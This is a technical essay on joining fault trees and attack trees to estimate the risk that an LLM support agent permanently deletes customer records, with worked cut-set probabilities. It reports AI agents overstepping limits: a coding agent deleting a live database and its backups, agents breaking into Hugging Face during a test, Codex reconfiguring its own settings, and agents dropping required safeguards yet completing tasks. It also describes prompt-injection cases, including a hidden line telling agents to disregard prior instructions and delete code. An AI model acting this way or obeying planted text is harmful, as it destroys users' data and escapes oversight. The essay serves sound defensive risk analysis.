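Researchers put model errors into fault trees before language-model agents were common. Dong, Huang and colleagues did so in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables and then docks by itself. A neural network recognises objects in the camera images, and other software plans a path around them.

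Dong and colleagues began with a HAZOP. For the data passed from object recognition to path planning, they listed misclassification as the cause of the deviation "wrong value". The consequences could include erratic navigation, a collision and a failed inspection. Because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences, a HAZOP row does not convert neatly into a fault tree. They therefore wrote out chains of events, each running from one cause to one consequence, and joined the chains with gates. One chain became the path from a misclassified object to the top event, the loss of a safe distance from the equipment under inspection.

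In the finished tree, a misclassification is a leaf, just as a propeller failure would be. Dong and colleagues count only errors that matter for safety. Mistaking a red traffic light for green may get somebody hurt, whereas mistaking green for red mainly causes delay. For the support agent, "the agent makes a mistake" is likewise too broad a leaf, since most of its mistakes delete nothing.

This approach is harder to apply to the agent's outputs. An object recogniser chooses from a fixed set of labels, so engineers can list the possible confusions. A language model can write any database command its credential allows, so the analyst has to group its errors by their effect on the records, such as deleting the wrong account or too many accounts.

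The component fault and deficiency tree represents such shortcomings separately from failures. Zeller (2022) proposed it in *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* as an extension of the component fault tree. He argues in *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees* that engineers who assess an AI system only for failures will miss the weaknesses of its algorithms. The extended tree keeps the original failures, gates and ports and adds deficiencies and the measures that mitigate them.

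For the support agent, "the service crashes" would be a failure and "the agent confuses accounts" would be a deficiency. A rule that the agent must ask the customer to confirm the account number would be a measure against the deficiency. Separating failures from deficiencies is useful because they need different remedies. A spare server helps when the service crashes, but a second copy of the same model is likely to misread the same ticket. Zeller's tree covers only accidents. Steiner and Liggesmeyer added attacks to the same underlying notation, so an analyst could in principle combine the two extensions.

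### Turning attack methods into leaves

Attack trees for AI also began with image recognition. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) deals with evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Putting stickers on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car is one example.

Yamaguchi's procedure takes attack methods from the research literature because no common catalogue of them existed. The analyst records each published method in a matrix with its properties, such as whether it works on physical objects and whether the attacker needs access to the model's internals. The analyst then writes attack scenarios and matches each one with suitable methods. A scenario with stickers, for example, needs a method that works on physical objects. Each scenario becomes a subtree with an AND gate, since the attacker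 must both generate a deceptive input and present it to the model.

The two halves need different evidence. Experiments show how often a method fools the model, whereas ordinary security data show how often somebody manages to tamper with a road sign. Yamaguchi computes the scenario's probability as

max(e·f) × p₁ × p₂ × …

where e is a method's measured error rate, f is a judgement between 0 and 1 of how readily attackers can use it, and each p is the probability of one conventional step. The maximum reflects an assumption that attackers choose the method with the best chance. Higher in the tree, however, Yamaguchi takes a weighted average over kinds of attack, with weights for how often each occurs. The same attackers thus choose the best method within a scenario but do not choose the best scenario.

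The separation is still useful for the support agent. Whether the agent obeys a planted instruction depends on the model, and the company can test this. Whether an attacker can get the instruction into a ticket depends on who can write tickets, and here every customer can.

Analysts can start from public threat lists. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes 12 types of attack and the damage each can do. Analysts then keep only the attacks that could contribute to the top event, here the deletion of a customer's records. They can drop model extraction, prompt stealing and the gathering of training data, which the paper classifies as only leaking information. Prompt injection stays on the list because it can corrupt internal data, and the attacker may need only the ability to send the model text.

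AISI Japan's list excludes conventional attacks, such as breaking into a network device to steal a model. AISI Japan assumes that organisations defend against these separately. An analyst who used only this list would miss the theft of the agent's database credential.

The number of leaves depends on what counts as a separate attack. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and counted 284 distinct attacks on AI agents. It doesn't count a new attack when only the wording or the targeted model changes. Malicious instructions in a web page and in an email can also count as one attack if they work by the same mechanism. A tree often needs finer distinctions. If the company's filter scans the text of tickets but not their attachments, the two routes need separate leaves, because the filter protects only one of them.

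Truong-Le and colleagues also distinguish when an attacker inserts malicious content from when it takes effect. A customer could put an instruction in an address field, where it does nothing until the agent reads that record weeks later. An analyst who looks only at incoming tickets would miss this route. The review excludes ordinary model errors and hallucinations, so it doesn't help fill in the accidental column.

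### From impacts to attack trees

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a full procedure for deriving attack trees for an AI agent. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and uses it to list the assets, such as databases and credentials. For each asset, the system's owner says how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be. The serious outcomes that could occur in that system become the roots of the attack trees.

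Each root splits into objectives that an attacker must achieve together. To steal data, for example, the attacker must manipulate the agent and also get the data out. Under each objective, the analyst lists techniques from public threat lists, and under each technique, the concrete routes shown in the data-flow diagram, which keep the tree specific to one system. For example, "indirect prompt injection through a support email" is a route under the technique "indirect prompt injection".

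The analyst rates the likelihood of each route as low, moderate or high. An objective takes the rating of its most likely route, and the whole scenario takes the rating of its least likely objective. A second table combines the scenario's likelihood with its impact to give a risk score from 1 to 9.

Van hamme and colleagues tried MATRA on a modelled deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In their scenario, a developer who runs a small booking service lets the assistant answer support emails, run commands and query the live customer database. They found nine harmful outcomes and rated the impact of eight as high.

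One scenario, in which a customer hides instructions in an email attachment to steal other customers' data, scored 9. Running the assistant's commands in a sandbox without network access left the score at 9, because the assistant could still send the data by email or put it in the address of an image that the developer's chat program fetched automatically. Restricting the email recipients and cleaning the assistant's output lowered the score to 3. The likelihood of manipulating the assistant stayed high throughout, because it has to read customer emails.

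Another scenario needs no attacker and closely resembles the support agent's accidental deletion. The developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The assistant writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them. The scenario scored 6, or 3 if the assistant could only read the database. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that analysts should assess accidents as rigorously as attacks when an agent can act on its own.

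The scenario scored 6 partly because Van hamme and colleagues give each scenario the highest rating across all sources. They rate accidental damage to the database's integrity as moderate and deliberate damage as high. With the accidental rating, the scenario would have scored 4. An analyst comparing accidents with attacks should keep the ratings separate unless the harm is the same, as it is for the support agent.

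No one appears to have published a combined tree for a language-model agent, though MATRA comes closest. Its trees for accidental failures have the same shape as its attack trees, with "unexpected LLM behaviour" in place of manipulation. But Van hamme and colleagues draw the two kinds separately, so no tree shows an accident and an attack causing harm together. The case study's scores come from expert ratings of a modelled system, so they rank risks but don't measure how often the events would happen.

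### Careless users, misusers and disobedient agents

Some events are hard to classify as either accidental failures or attacks. The simplest example is a careless customer who types the wrong account number. The customer intends no harm, so the event is an accidental failure, even though every part of the system works. Van hamme and colleagues also treat user error as accidental.

A misuser breaks the rules on purpose but does not want the harm that follows. Suppose a customer who wants to close an account faster uses text from an online forum to make the agent skip its checks, and the agent also deletes other customers' records. The loss is an accident in the sense that nobody intended it. But past accident rates are a poor guide to how often it will happen, because other customers will copy the trick if it works and may look for another if the company blocks it.

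It helps to record whether anyone intended the harm at each leaf, because this determines the leaf's label. It also helps to record whether the cause adapts to the company's defences, because this determines how to estimate the leaf. Misusers and attackers adapt, but a failing disk does not.

The hardest case is an agent that acts against its instructions with no outside attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test likely broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find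 out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This could be classed as an accident, because no person meant to harm Hugging Face, or as an attack, because the agents took deliberate steps towards a goal. The choice makes a large difference to the calculation. Suppose the company tells the support agent to keep the ticket queue short, and there is a 1 per cent chance in a given year that the agent starts deleting the accounts that send the most tickets. Suppose also that the backups are unusable 5 per cent of the time.

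If the analyst classifies the event as a fault and assumes a single deletion, the probability of permanent loss is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. But if staff restore the accounts, the tickets return, and the agent may delete the accounts again. Over ten deletions, if the state of the backups is independent each time, the chance that at least one deletion is permanent is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The probability of permanent loss is then about 0.004, eight times the first figure.

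The fault label can also lead to misleading failure rates. METR's figures would give a failure rate of 58 per cent of agents, but the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, so their attacks are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

Classifying the event as an attack captures the persistence. However, attack calculations often assume that somebody is already trying, which would leave out the 1 per cent and give a figure of 0.40 that can't be compared with the yearly probabilities of the accidents in the same tree. Attacker profiles don't fit well either, since an agent doesn't take bribes or fear prison.

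The event might not even be on the list of attacks. Van hamme and colleagues keep only attackers who have a credible motive and a way into the system. A security team at Hugging Face that asked who might want to break in would probably not have thought of an agent looking for information about its own test.

A third class avoids these problems but takes more work. The analyst first estimates how often the agent starts to act against its instructions, as for a fault. The analyst then estimates what the agent could achieve with its permissions and skills, as for an attack. In the example this gives 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. The first estimate will usually be very uncertain, and both can change whenever the company updates the model.

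A static tree can represent the third class without a new gate. An AND gate joins the failure leaf "the agent starts acting against its instructions" to attack leaves for the steps that follow. These attack leaves need their own label. Otherwise, software would report a mixed cut set, which would imply that an outsider was involved.

The third class should stay narrow. Syed and colleagues separate alignment failures from safety failures, but their alignment class includes both agents that pursue the wrong goal and agents that misread an instruction. The calculation should separate the two. If the database refuses a command that came from a misreading, the attempted deletion usually ends there, so the event can remain an ordinary failure. An agent pursuing the wrong goal may look for another way to delete the records.

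## Joining the two sides and finding the shared nodes

Once the analysts have listed the failures and attacks, they have to find the shared nodes, which are events or conditions that lie on both an accident path and an attack path. If they overlook a shared node, the tree will be missing mixed cut sets, and if they merge two events that only look alike, it will include cut sets that could never cause the harm.

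### How accidents and attacks meet

An attack can cause an event that is already in the fault tree. Steiner has security experts search a finished fault tree from the top event down and ask whether an attacker could cause each event, for instance by faking a message, tampering with data or overloading a service. If so, they insert an OR gate and attach both the old causes and the new attack to it, leaving everything above the gate unchanged.

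*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) joins a fault tree and an attack tree for a drone that might fly into a person. The drone can go out of control if messages from its control computer get lost. A poor connection can cause this loss, and so can an attacker who floods the receiving components with traffic. Pekaric and colleagues added the event "messages get lost" to the fault tree so that the attack tree could attach there.

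An accidental failure can also make an attack possible, as when the support agent's ticket filter crashes. The failure and the attack step then go under an AND gate.

Accidents and attacks can also depend on the same condition. If the agent's credential lets it delete thousands of records at once, either a misread ticket or a planted instruction can cause a mass deletion. Analysts easily leave this condition out because the credential works as the company set it up, so it belongs on neither the list of failures nor the list of attacks. One way to find such conditions is to ask, for each harmful action, what must already be true for it to do damage.

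Steiner considers two ways of building the combined tree. Safety and security experts can each draw a complete tree and then look for common events, or security experts can extend a tree that the safety experts have finished. Drawing two complete trees may leave out fewer causes, but it takes more work. Steiner chooses to extend the fault tree because, in his view, a system is usually either security critical, like a database, or safety critical, like a machine. The support agent fits neither description neatly, since accidents and attacks both threaten its database, so two separate trees are worth the extra work.

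### A test for shared nodes

Names are a poor guide to which events match. Steiner warns that two trees may use different names for events with the same effect, or the same name for events that mean different things. For example, a safety engineer may write "database unavailable" to mean that the server is down and can be restarted with its data intact. A security engineer may use the same words for a database that an attacker has encrypted, which a restart won't fix.

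An event in the attack tree and an event in the fault tree can be treated as the same node if they leave the system in the same state and lead to the same consequences, whatever the cause. To check this, analysts can describe the state to a colleague without saying how it came about, then ask what else would have to happen before the top event occurs. If the colleague needs to know the cause before answering, the events are not the same node.

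Suppose the agent deletes 5,000 customers' records, either because it misreads a ticket or because it follows a planted instruction. In both cases, the records are missing from the database and the company needs a working backup, so "The records are gone from the database" is a shared node.

If the planted instruction also makes the agent delete its activity log, staff can no longer see which records are missing, so a restore that would have worked after the accident may leave gaps. The missing records are still a shared node, but the log's deletion needs a separate event on the attack path.

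The test can also show that an attack affects more of the tree than the analysts first thought. Pekaric and colleagues mention that flooding the drone's components can leave them unable to keep up with their calculations. A poor connection loses messages but does not overload the components. An analyst who attached the flooding attack only to "messages get lost" would miss the overload.

An attack and a random fault belong at the same node if they have the same effects, regardless of how often each occurs. Steiner notes that jamming a communication channel has the same effects as a random fault in it, so an ordinary safety analysis should already have covered those effects. But the engineers may have judged the random fault too rare to need a safeguard, and adding the attack to the node may change that decision.

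Causes that lead to a shared node keep their own leaves. For example, a backup that fails to restore and a backup that an attacker has destroyed are different events with different labels, but both feed the OR gate "the company cannot restore the records".

### Drawing one event twice

If the analysts miss a shared node, the same event appears in the tree as two unrelated leaves. For example, the safety team might write "the agent's credential is too broad" and the security team might write "the attacker gains deletion rights through the agent" when both are describing the same setting on the same credential.

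Under an OR gate, the duplicate makes the harm look more likely than it is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the credential is too broad, and everything else needed for the loss is certain. The chance of loss is then 10 per cent. If each branch has its own independent copy of the leaf, the calculation gives 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

Under an AND gate, the duplicate makes the harm look less likely, as with the two pumps that shared a power supply. Suppose the same credential also gives access to the backups, so that an attacker needs it to destroy them. With P for the broad credential, D for an accidental deletion and B for the attacker's action against the backups, the correct cut set is

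P·D·P·B = P·D·B.

If the analysts draw P as two leaves, the cut set becomes P₁·D·P₂·B. The credential then contributes 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) instead of 10 per cent.

Analysts can fix this by drawing the event once and connecting it to both parents. If that makes the diagram hard to read, they can draw the event in two places under one identifier, as long as their software treats both copies as the same leaf.

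### The support agent's full tree

The support agent's tree now needs three accidental failures, three attack steps and one shared condition:

- Permanent loss of customer records (AND)
  - **P:** the credential permits mass deletion (condition)
  - A mass deletion starts (OR)
    - **F1:** the agent misreads an instruction and starts a mass deletion (failure)
    - **F2:** an unclear error makes the agent repeat or widen a deletion (failure)
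    - The agent carries out an attacker's instruction (AND)
      - **A1:** planted text reaches the agent (attack)
      - **A2:** the agent obeys it (attack)
  - The company cannot restore the records (OR)
    - **F3:** the backup fails to restore (failure)
    - **A3:** an attacker destroys the backup (attack)

In F1, the agent misunderstands what it has to do. In F2, it starts a legitimate deletion, receives a message such as "operation incomplete", and mistakenly retries with a condition that matches far more records.

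A2 counts as an attack step even though it describes the agent's behaviour, because the agent is responding to text that an attacker planted. A1 covers everything needed to get that text to the agent, including getting past the ticket filter. The analysts can break A1 down later.

The top event is

P·(F1 + F2 + A1·A2)·(F3 + A3).

A mass deletion can start in three ways and the restore can fail in two, so multiplying out gives six combinations. None contains another, so all six are minimal cut sets.

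| Minimal cut set | Type |
|---|---|
| {P, F1, F3} | Accidental |
| {P, F2, F3} | Accidental |
| {P, F1, A3} | Mixed |
| {P, F2, A3} | Mixed |
| {P, A1, A2, F3} | Mixed |
| {P, A1, A2, A3} | Attack-only |

P does not affect the type, because it is neither a failure nor an attack.

A separate fault tree would have contained P·(F1 + F2)·F3, which gives the two accidental sets. A separate attack tree would have contained P·A1·A2·A3, which gives the attack-only set. The three mixed sets, half of the total, would have appeared in neither tree.

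The most worrying omission is {P, A1, A2, F3}. Destroying the backup probably requires access to another account, so a security team with only the attack tree might conclude that few customers could cause the loss. But if the backup already fails to restore, any customer could try to cause it.

In the sets {P, F1, A3} and {P, F2, A3}, the attack comes before the accident. An extortion gang might destroy the backups but lose its access before it reaches the database, and the security team might close the incident because the customer records are intact. Until somebody rebuilds the backups, one ordinary mistake by the agent is enough to lose the records for good.

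### Using the three types of cut set

Steiner sorts cut sets into the same three types and ranks each type separately. Within each type, he starts with the smallest sets and gives more weight to leaves that appear in many of them. For the support agent, P comes first because it appears in all six cut sets. F3 and A3 appear in three each, and the other leaves in two each.

He trusts estimates for attack-only sets less than estimates for accidental ones, though he does not consider the sets themselves worse. Attack-only sets depend entirely on people outside the system, whose tools get cheaper and whose motives change. He therefore recommends adding countermeasures that turn attack-only sets into mixed ones. A mixed set also needs an accidental failure, so it cannot be more likely than that failure, and engineers have established ways to make such failures rarer.

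Suppose the company adds a limiter that stops the agent after 20 deletions in an hour. A mass deletion now also requires the limiter to fail. If L stands for that failure, the attack-only set becomes {P, L, A1, A2, A3}, which is mixed.

This works only if the attacker cannot cause L. If the agent can change the limiter's settings, an attacker can plant an instruction to switch the limiter off. L then needs an OR gate over an accidental failure and an attack step, and the attack-only set returns with one extra step. The limiter's past failure rate would then no longer cap the likelihood of a successful attack.

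In reply to Steiner and Liggesmeyer's remark about improbable failures, Kolb and colleagues point out that the same is true of any event, not just an accidental failure. An attack step that is hard enough would protect the records as well as a reliable limiter.

The labels need care because they can change the sorting even when the system has not changed. In Steiner's example of a controller whose output is too high, one mixed set combines an attacker who tampers with a value and a controller with no error handling. He treats the missing error handling as an accidental event with a probability of one in ten million. But a design either includes error handling or does not, so this is closer to a condition like P. If the support agent's analysts labelled P as an accident, their attack-only set would become mixed and disappear from the list that Steiner trusts least.

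Breaking down a leaf can also turn an attack-only set into a mixed one. This happens if the analysts replace A1 with "an attacker writes the instruction" and "the filter is down". The replacement is correct if the filter catches every planted instruction while it is running. If an attacker can word the instruction so that a working filter misses it, the tree needs that route as well, and the attack-only set remains.

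### An accident and two attempted attacks

A database deletion on 24 April 2026 shows most of the accident path. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, a cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental companies lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

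The agent had been working in a test environment. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* reports that the agent encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which it guessed was limited to the test environment. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the access token the agent used had a narrow purpose but broad permissions.

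The token corresponds to P. The cause is closest to F2, because an error prompted a deletion that went much further than the agent apparently expected. This part of the account is less certain than the rest. Landymore cautions in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that the founder relied heavily on the agent's explanation of what it had done.

The backups were lost because they were on the same volume as the database. Neither F3 nor A3 covers this, since the backups had not failed and nobody had attacked them. The support agent's tree would need another condition, V, for backups stored on the same volume as the database, under the OR gate for "the company cannot restore the records". If V holds, {P, V, F1}, {P, V, F2} and {P, V, A1, A2} are all cut sets. One mass deletion then destroys both the records and the backups, so an attacker needs no separate way into the backups.

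PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered the deleted data, so the incident does not count as permanent loss. Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, and ITPro reports that the company has since extended this to deletions made through its API.

Planted text has also told agents to delete code. Jacobs, in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, describes a release of jqwik, a Java testing tool. Its developer, Johannes Link, opposes generative AI and added a line to the tool's output telling AI agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Control characters hid the line from people watching a terminal, but an agent reading the raw output could still see it.

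Ramon Batllet, the developer who raised the alarm, noted that Claude recognised the instruction and ignored it, so A1 happened without A2. The line belongs on the attack side because Link deliberately wrote a destructive instruction for other people's agents, though he may have meant it as a protest.

The jqwik line and the PocketOS deletion share a node: the agent's authority to delete. If an agent with PocketOS's token had obeyed a planted instruction to delete the volume, it could have sent Railway the same command as in the accident. Railway's interface required no confirmation, so the command would have deleted the volume and its backups, as it did in the accident. A 48-hour undo period would help in both cases if somebody noticed the deletion in time.

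A2 seems much more likely with some agents and texts than with others. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that researchers at Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines, but it told OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious software package. Forever's software stopped the installation there. In the researchers' tests, Codex ran the malware or a harmless substitute in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Most attempts used the substitute, which opened a calculator.

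The researchers wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, with an instruction to send its requests through an attacker's server. Claude followed that instruction about half the time. The two rates are not a fair comparison of the agents because the files contained different instructions, and neither file contained an instruction to delete anything. Forever Security also sells protection against such attacks. Still, the results show that an agent's refusal of one crude instruction, like the line in jqwik, is weak evidence that it will refuse a longer, more mundane one.

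Codex also changed its own settings before it installed the package, and the change affected every later session on the computer. This weakness would make the company's deletion limiter ineffective. A safeguard that the agent can reconfigure belongs partly on the attack side of the tree.

### When recovery from a fault removes a safeguard

Agents often keep working after a tool fails, so an accidental failure can create an opening for an attack. Suppose the support agent has to scan every attachment before opening it. The scanner goes down, and the agent opens an attachment anyway to finish the ticket. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in that attachment, the instruction now reaches the agent.

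Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested how often agents drop a safeguard like this. They gave seven language models 12 kinds of task involving files, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protection, such as copying a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it. Some runs had no faults, some had random faults, and some had faults aimed at the service that provided the protection. Ma and colleagues judged the results by what the agents did to the files and databases, not by the agents' own reports.

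After a fault, the agents dropped a required protection in 9 of 247 runs with random faults (3.6 per cent) and 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults (16.5 per cent). Part of the difference is because the agents encountered one kind of fault more often than the other. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a company that checked only whether tickets were closed would usually have missed the problem.

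The runs with random faults represent accidents better, because in the targeted runs Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who could make a service fail, for example by using up a request allowance that the service shares with another program. In both kinds of run, they measured the loss of a protection, not whether somebody then exploited it. The study therefore supports one link in the support agent's tree, from a fault to a missing safeguard, but gives no probability for the whole path to a lost database.

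To add this path to the tree, the analysts can break down A1 for attachments. Let W mean that an attacker hides an instruction in an attachment, S that the scanner is unavailable, and R that the agent opens the attachment anyway. Then

A1 = W·S·R.

S and R are accidental failures, so every cut set that included A1 now contains both failures and attack steps. If an attacker can exhaust the scanner's request allowance, the tree also needs an attack step as an alternative to S. The path through that step is still not attack-only, because it also requires the agent to carry on without the scan (R).

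The fault-free runs complicate this picture. Agents left out a required protection in 84 of 251 of them, about a third. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 targeted runs it had worked without protection from the start. If K means that the agent skips the scan although the scanner is working, the branch becomes

A1 = W·(S·R + K).

An analyst who listed an outage as the only cause of the missing scan would leave out K. Making the scanner more reliable would then appear to close a route that is still open.

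F2 attributes the agent's behaviour to an unclear error, but clearer messages may not remove it. In a further experiment with four models, Ma and colleagues varied how the protection service reported its failure. Agents dropped a protection in 43 of 143 runs when the message reported a failure explicitly, 44 of 143 when it described the operation as incomplete, and 48 of 142 when it gave the status as unknown. In 68 runs, an agent carried on although a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. These runs did not test mass deletions.

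The models also differed too much for one figure to apply to all of them. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 targeted runs, while Qwen Plus lost them far more often with targeted faults than without. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so a company would need to test the model it uses.

Ma and colleagues had more success when they took the decision away from the agent and placed a check before each sensitive operation that blocked it unless the required protection was in place. They saw no lost protections in 576 planned runs with the check, compared with 97 in 288 without it. Blocking alone often left work unfinished. When services were failing, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when it also received guidance on permitted alternatives.

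For the support agent, the ticket system could refuse to release an attachment without a valid scan result. R and K would then no longer be enough to expose the agent to an unscanned file. The analysts would replace them with a failure of the ticket system's check and would have to ask again whether an attacker could cause that failure.

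## Putting numbers on failures and attacks

The six cut sets show how the company could lose its customer records, but not how likely each set is. To rank them, the analysts need a probability for every leaf, and the probability of a failure means something different from the probability of an attack.

### Chance and choice

A failure rate describes chance events that repeat under similar conditions. If one restore in twenty has failed in the past, about one in twenty will probably fail next year, as long as nobody changes the equipment. The probability of an attack depends on what the attacker chooses to do, which changes with the defence. Once the company starts scanning attachments, an attacker who notices will write the instruction in the ticket itself. Stoelinga and colleagues therefore consider past data on attacks of little value.

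Analysts can estimate an attack's probability more easily if they split it into the chance that somebody attempts the attack and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of an attempt depends on who wants the harm and what resources the attack would take. The chance of success depends more on the system, which the company can test. In the support agent's tree, the probability of A1 (planted text reaches the agent) depends mostly on whether somebody tries, because any customer can write a ticket, while A2 (the agent obeys the text) determines whether the attempt succeeds.

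The probability for A3, the destruction of the backup, combines the chance that somebody tries with the chance that they succeed. A monthly probability of 0.01 could mean that somebody tries about once in 100 months and always succeeds, because the backup has no effective protection. It could also mean that somebody tries about once in ten months and the backup's protection stops nine attempts out of ten.

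### Two readings of an OR gate

Suppose an attacker can plant an instruction in the text of a ticket, which works with probability 0.10, or in an attachment, which works with probability 0.04. In a fault tree, an OR gate over these two leaves gives the chance that at least one of them happens:

1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.04) = 0.136.

In an attack tree, the same gate often gives the attacker's best option, which is 0.10.

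In *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga attribute the difference to what the leaves represent. A machine's components all run at the same time, so any of them can fail, whereas an attacker may pick the most promising attack and ignore the rest. In the paper's small example, the same tree gives 0.455 as a fault tree and 0.35 as an attack tree.

For the support agent, 0.136 is right if the attacker tries both routes and they succeed or fail independently. Trying both is realistic when tickets are free to send. The lower figure is right if the attacker knows which route is better and gets only one try, perhaps because the company closes any account that sends a suspicious ticket. An attacker who has one try and picks a route by tossing a coin succeeds with probability 0.07.

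Taking the best option can also understate the risk from an attacker who makes only one attempt. If the attacker can find out beforehand which routes are open that day, the attack fails only when both are closed, so the chance of success is again 0.136.

The two readings are special cases of one calculation. The attacker chooses which steps to attempt, and the fault-tree formula then gives the chance that at least one of them works. An attacker who can afford every step gets the fault-tree result, and one who can afford only one step gets the maximum. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's two-component example, in which the attacker pays for each attack separately, works this way.

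An OR gate that joins a failure to an attack needs the fault-tree formula, because the failure can happen whatever the attacker chooses. Taking the maximum of F3 (0.05) and A3 (0.01) would give 0.05, and protecting the backup from attackers would appear to have no effect.

Stoelinga and colleagues surveyed six combinations of attack trees and fault trees and found that the analysis methods for all six ignore this difference. They call for two separate OR gates. (A summary table in their paper has "min" for the attack-tree version, but this is evidently a slip, since the text gives the maximum.) Until software offers both gates, analysts can label each OR gate "chance" or "choice" by hand. Beside each choice gate, they should record how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker can find out beforehand. AND gates are simpler because both kinds of tree multiply the probabilities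 of independent events.

### The support agent's monthly figure

The analysts also have to fix a period, since a monthly and a yearly probability can't go into the same product. The example uses a month:

| Leaf | Probability per month |
|---|---|
| P: the credential permits mass deletion | 1 |
| F1: the agent misreads an instruction and starts a mass deletion | 0.02 |
| F2: an unclear error makes the agent repeat or widen a deletion | 0.01 |
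| F3: the backup fails to restore | 0.05 |
| A1: planted text reaches the agent | 0.30 |
| A2: the agent obeys it, given A1 | 0.10 |
| A3: an attacker destroys the backup | 0.01 |

P is 1 because the company knows that the credential is too broad. A2 is the probability for the whole month rather than for each ticket. If an attacker sends 15 tickets and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, A2 is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.14.

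Both OR gates are chance gates, because each has at least one failure under it. The probability that a mass deletion starts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.0589.

The probability that the company cannot restore the records is

1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.01) = 0.0595.

Permanent loss requires P and both of these, so its probability is 1 × 0.0589 × 0.0595, or about 0.0035 per month. If the months are independent, the probability over a year is about 4 per cent.

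The cut sets show where the figure comes from:

| Minimal cut set | Type | Probability per month |
|---|---|---|
| {P, A1, A2, F3} | Mixed | 0.0015 |
| {P, F1, F3} | Accidental | 0.0010 |
| {P, F2, F3} | Accidental | 0.0005 |
| {P, A1, A2, A3} | Attack-only | 0.0003 |
| {P, F1, A3} | Mixed | 0.0002 |
| {P, F2, A3} | Mixed | 0.0001 |

The probabilities of the cut sets add up to 0.0036, slightly more than the exact result, because the sum counts a month twice if two cut sets occur in it. The sum is a good approximation when the probabilities are small, and it is never lower than the exact result.

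The mixed sets contribute 0.0018, half of the sum. Two separate trees would have given about 0.0015 for accidents and 0.0003 for attacks, which together make up only half of the risk.

All of this assumes that the leaves are independent, which is doubtful where one attacker could be behind both A1 and A3.

### Evidence for the failures

F3 is the easiest leaf to measure, because the company can restore a backup every month and see whether it works. One failure in 20 tests gives an estimated failure probability of 0.05, but with so few tests the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.25.

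Counting incidents works less well for F1, since a mass deletion should be rare. If the company has run the agent for a year without one, the monthly probability could still be as high as 22 per cent at the same level of confidence. The company will probably replace the model before it has collected enough months of data.

Public incidents don't provide the missing rates. The PocketOS deletion shows that a coding agent can erase a live database after an error, but calculating how often this happens would also require the number of agents that ran into similar errors that month and deleted nothing, which nobody knows.

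Engineers can collect data faster by testing the agent than by waiting for failures in operation. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tickets a month. A monthly probability of 0.02 then corresponds to about one mass deletion in 500,000 tickets, and engineers would have to run about 1.5 million test tickets without a mass deletion to show that the rate is no higher. They can run far fewer if they test only tickets that ask for a deletion, but then they must know how common such tickets are. The test tickets must also resemble real ones, including the confusing ones.

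### Prompt-injection tests

Researchers have measured A2 far more often than F1. For example, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The 464 participants planted instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent would read. Of their approximately 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

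The same competition data also give a higher success rate. Participants could try out an attack before submitting it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded. Attackers can also practise on a public support desk's agent before the real attempt, so the higher rate is closer to what the company should expect.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as a measure of how often real attacks happen. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas real attackers usually have to find this out. But the competition was harder than an attack on the support agent in one respect, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of it. Someone who wants to destroy customer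 records may not care whether the reply reveals the attack.

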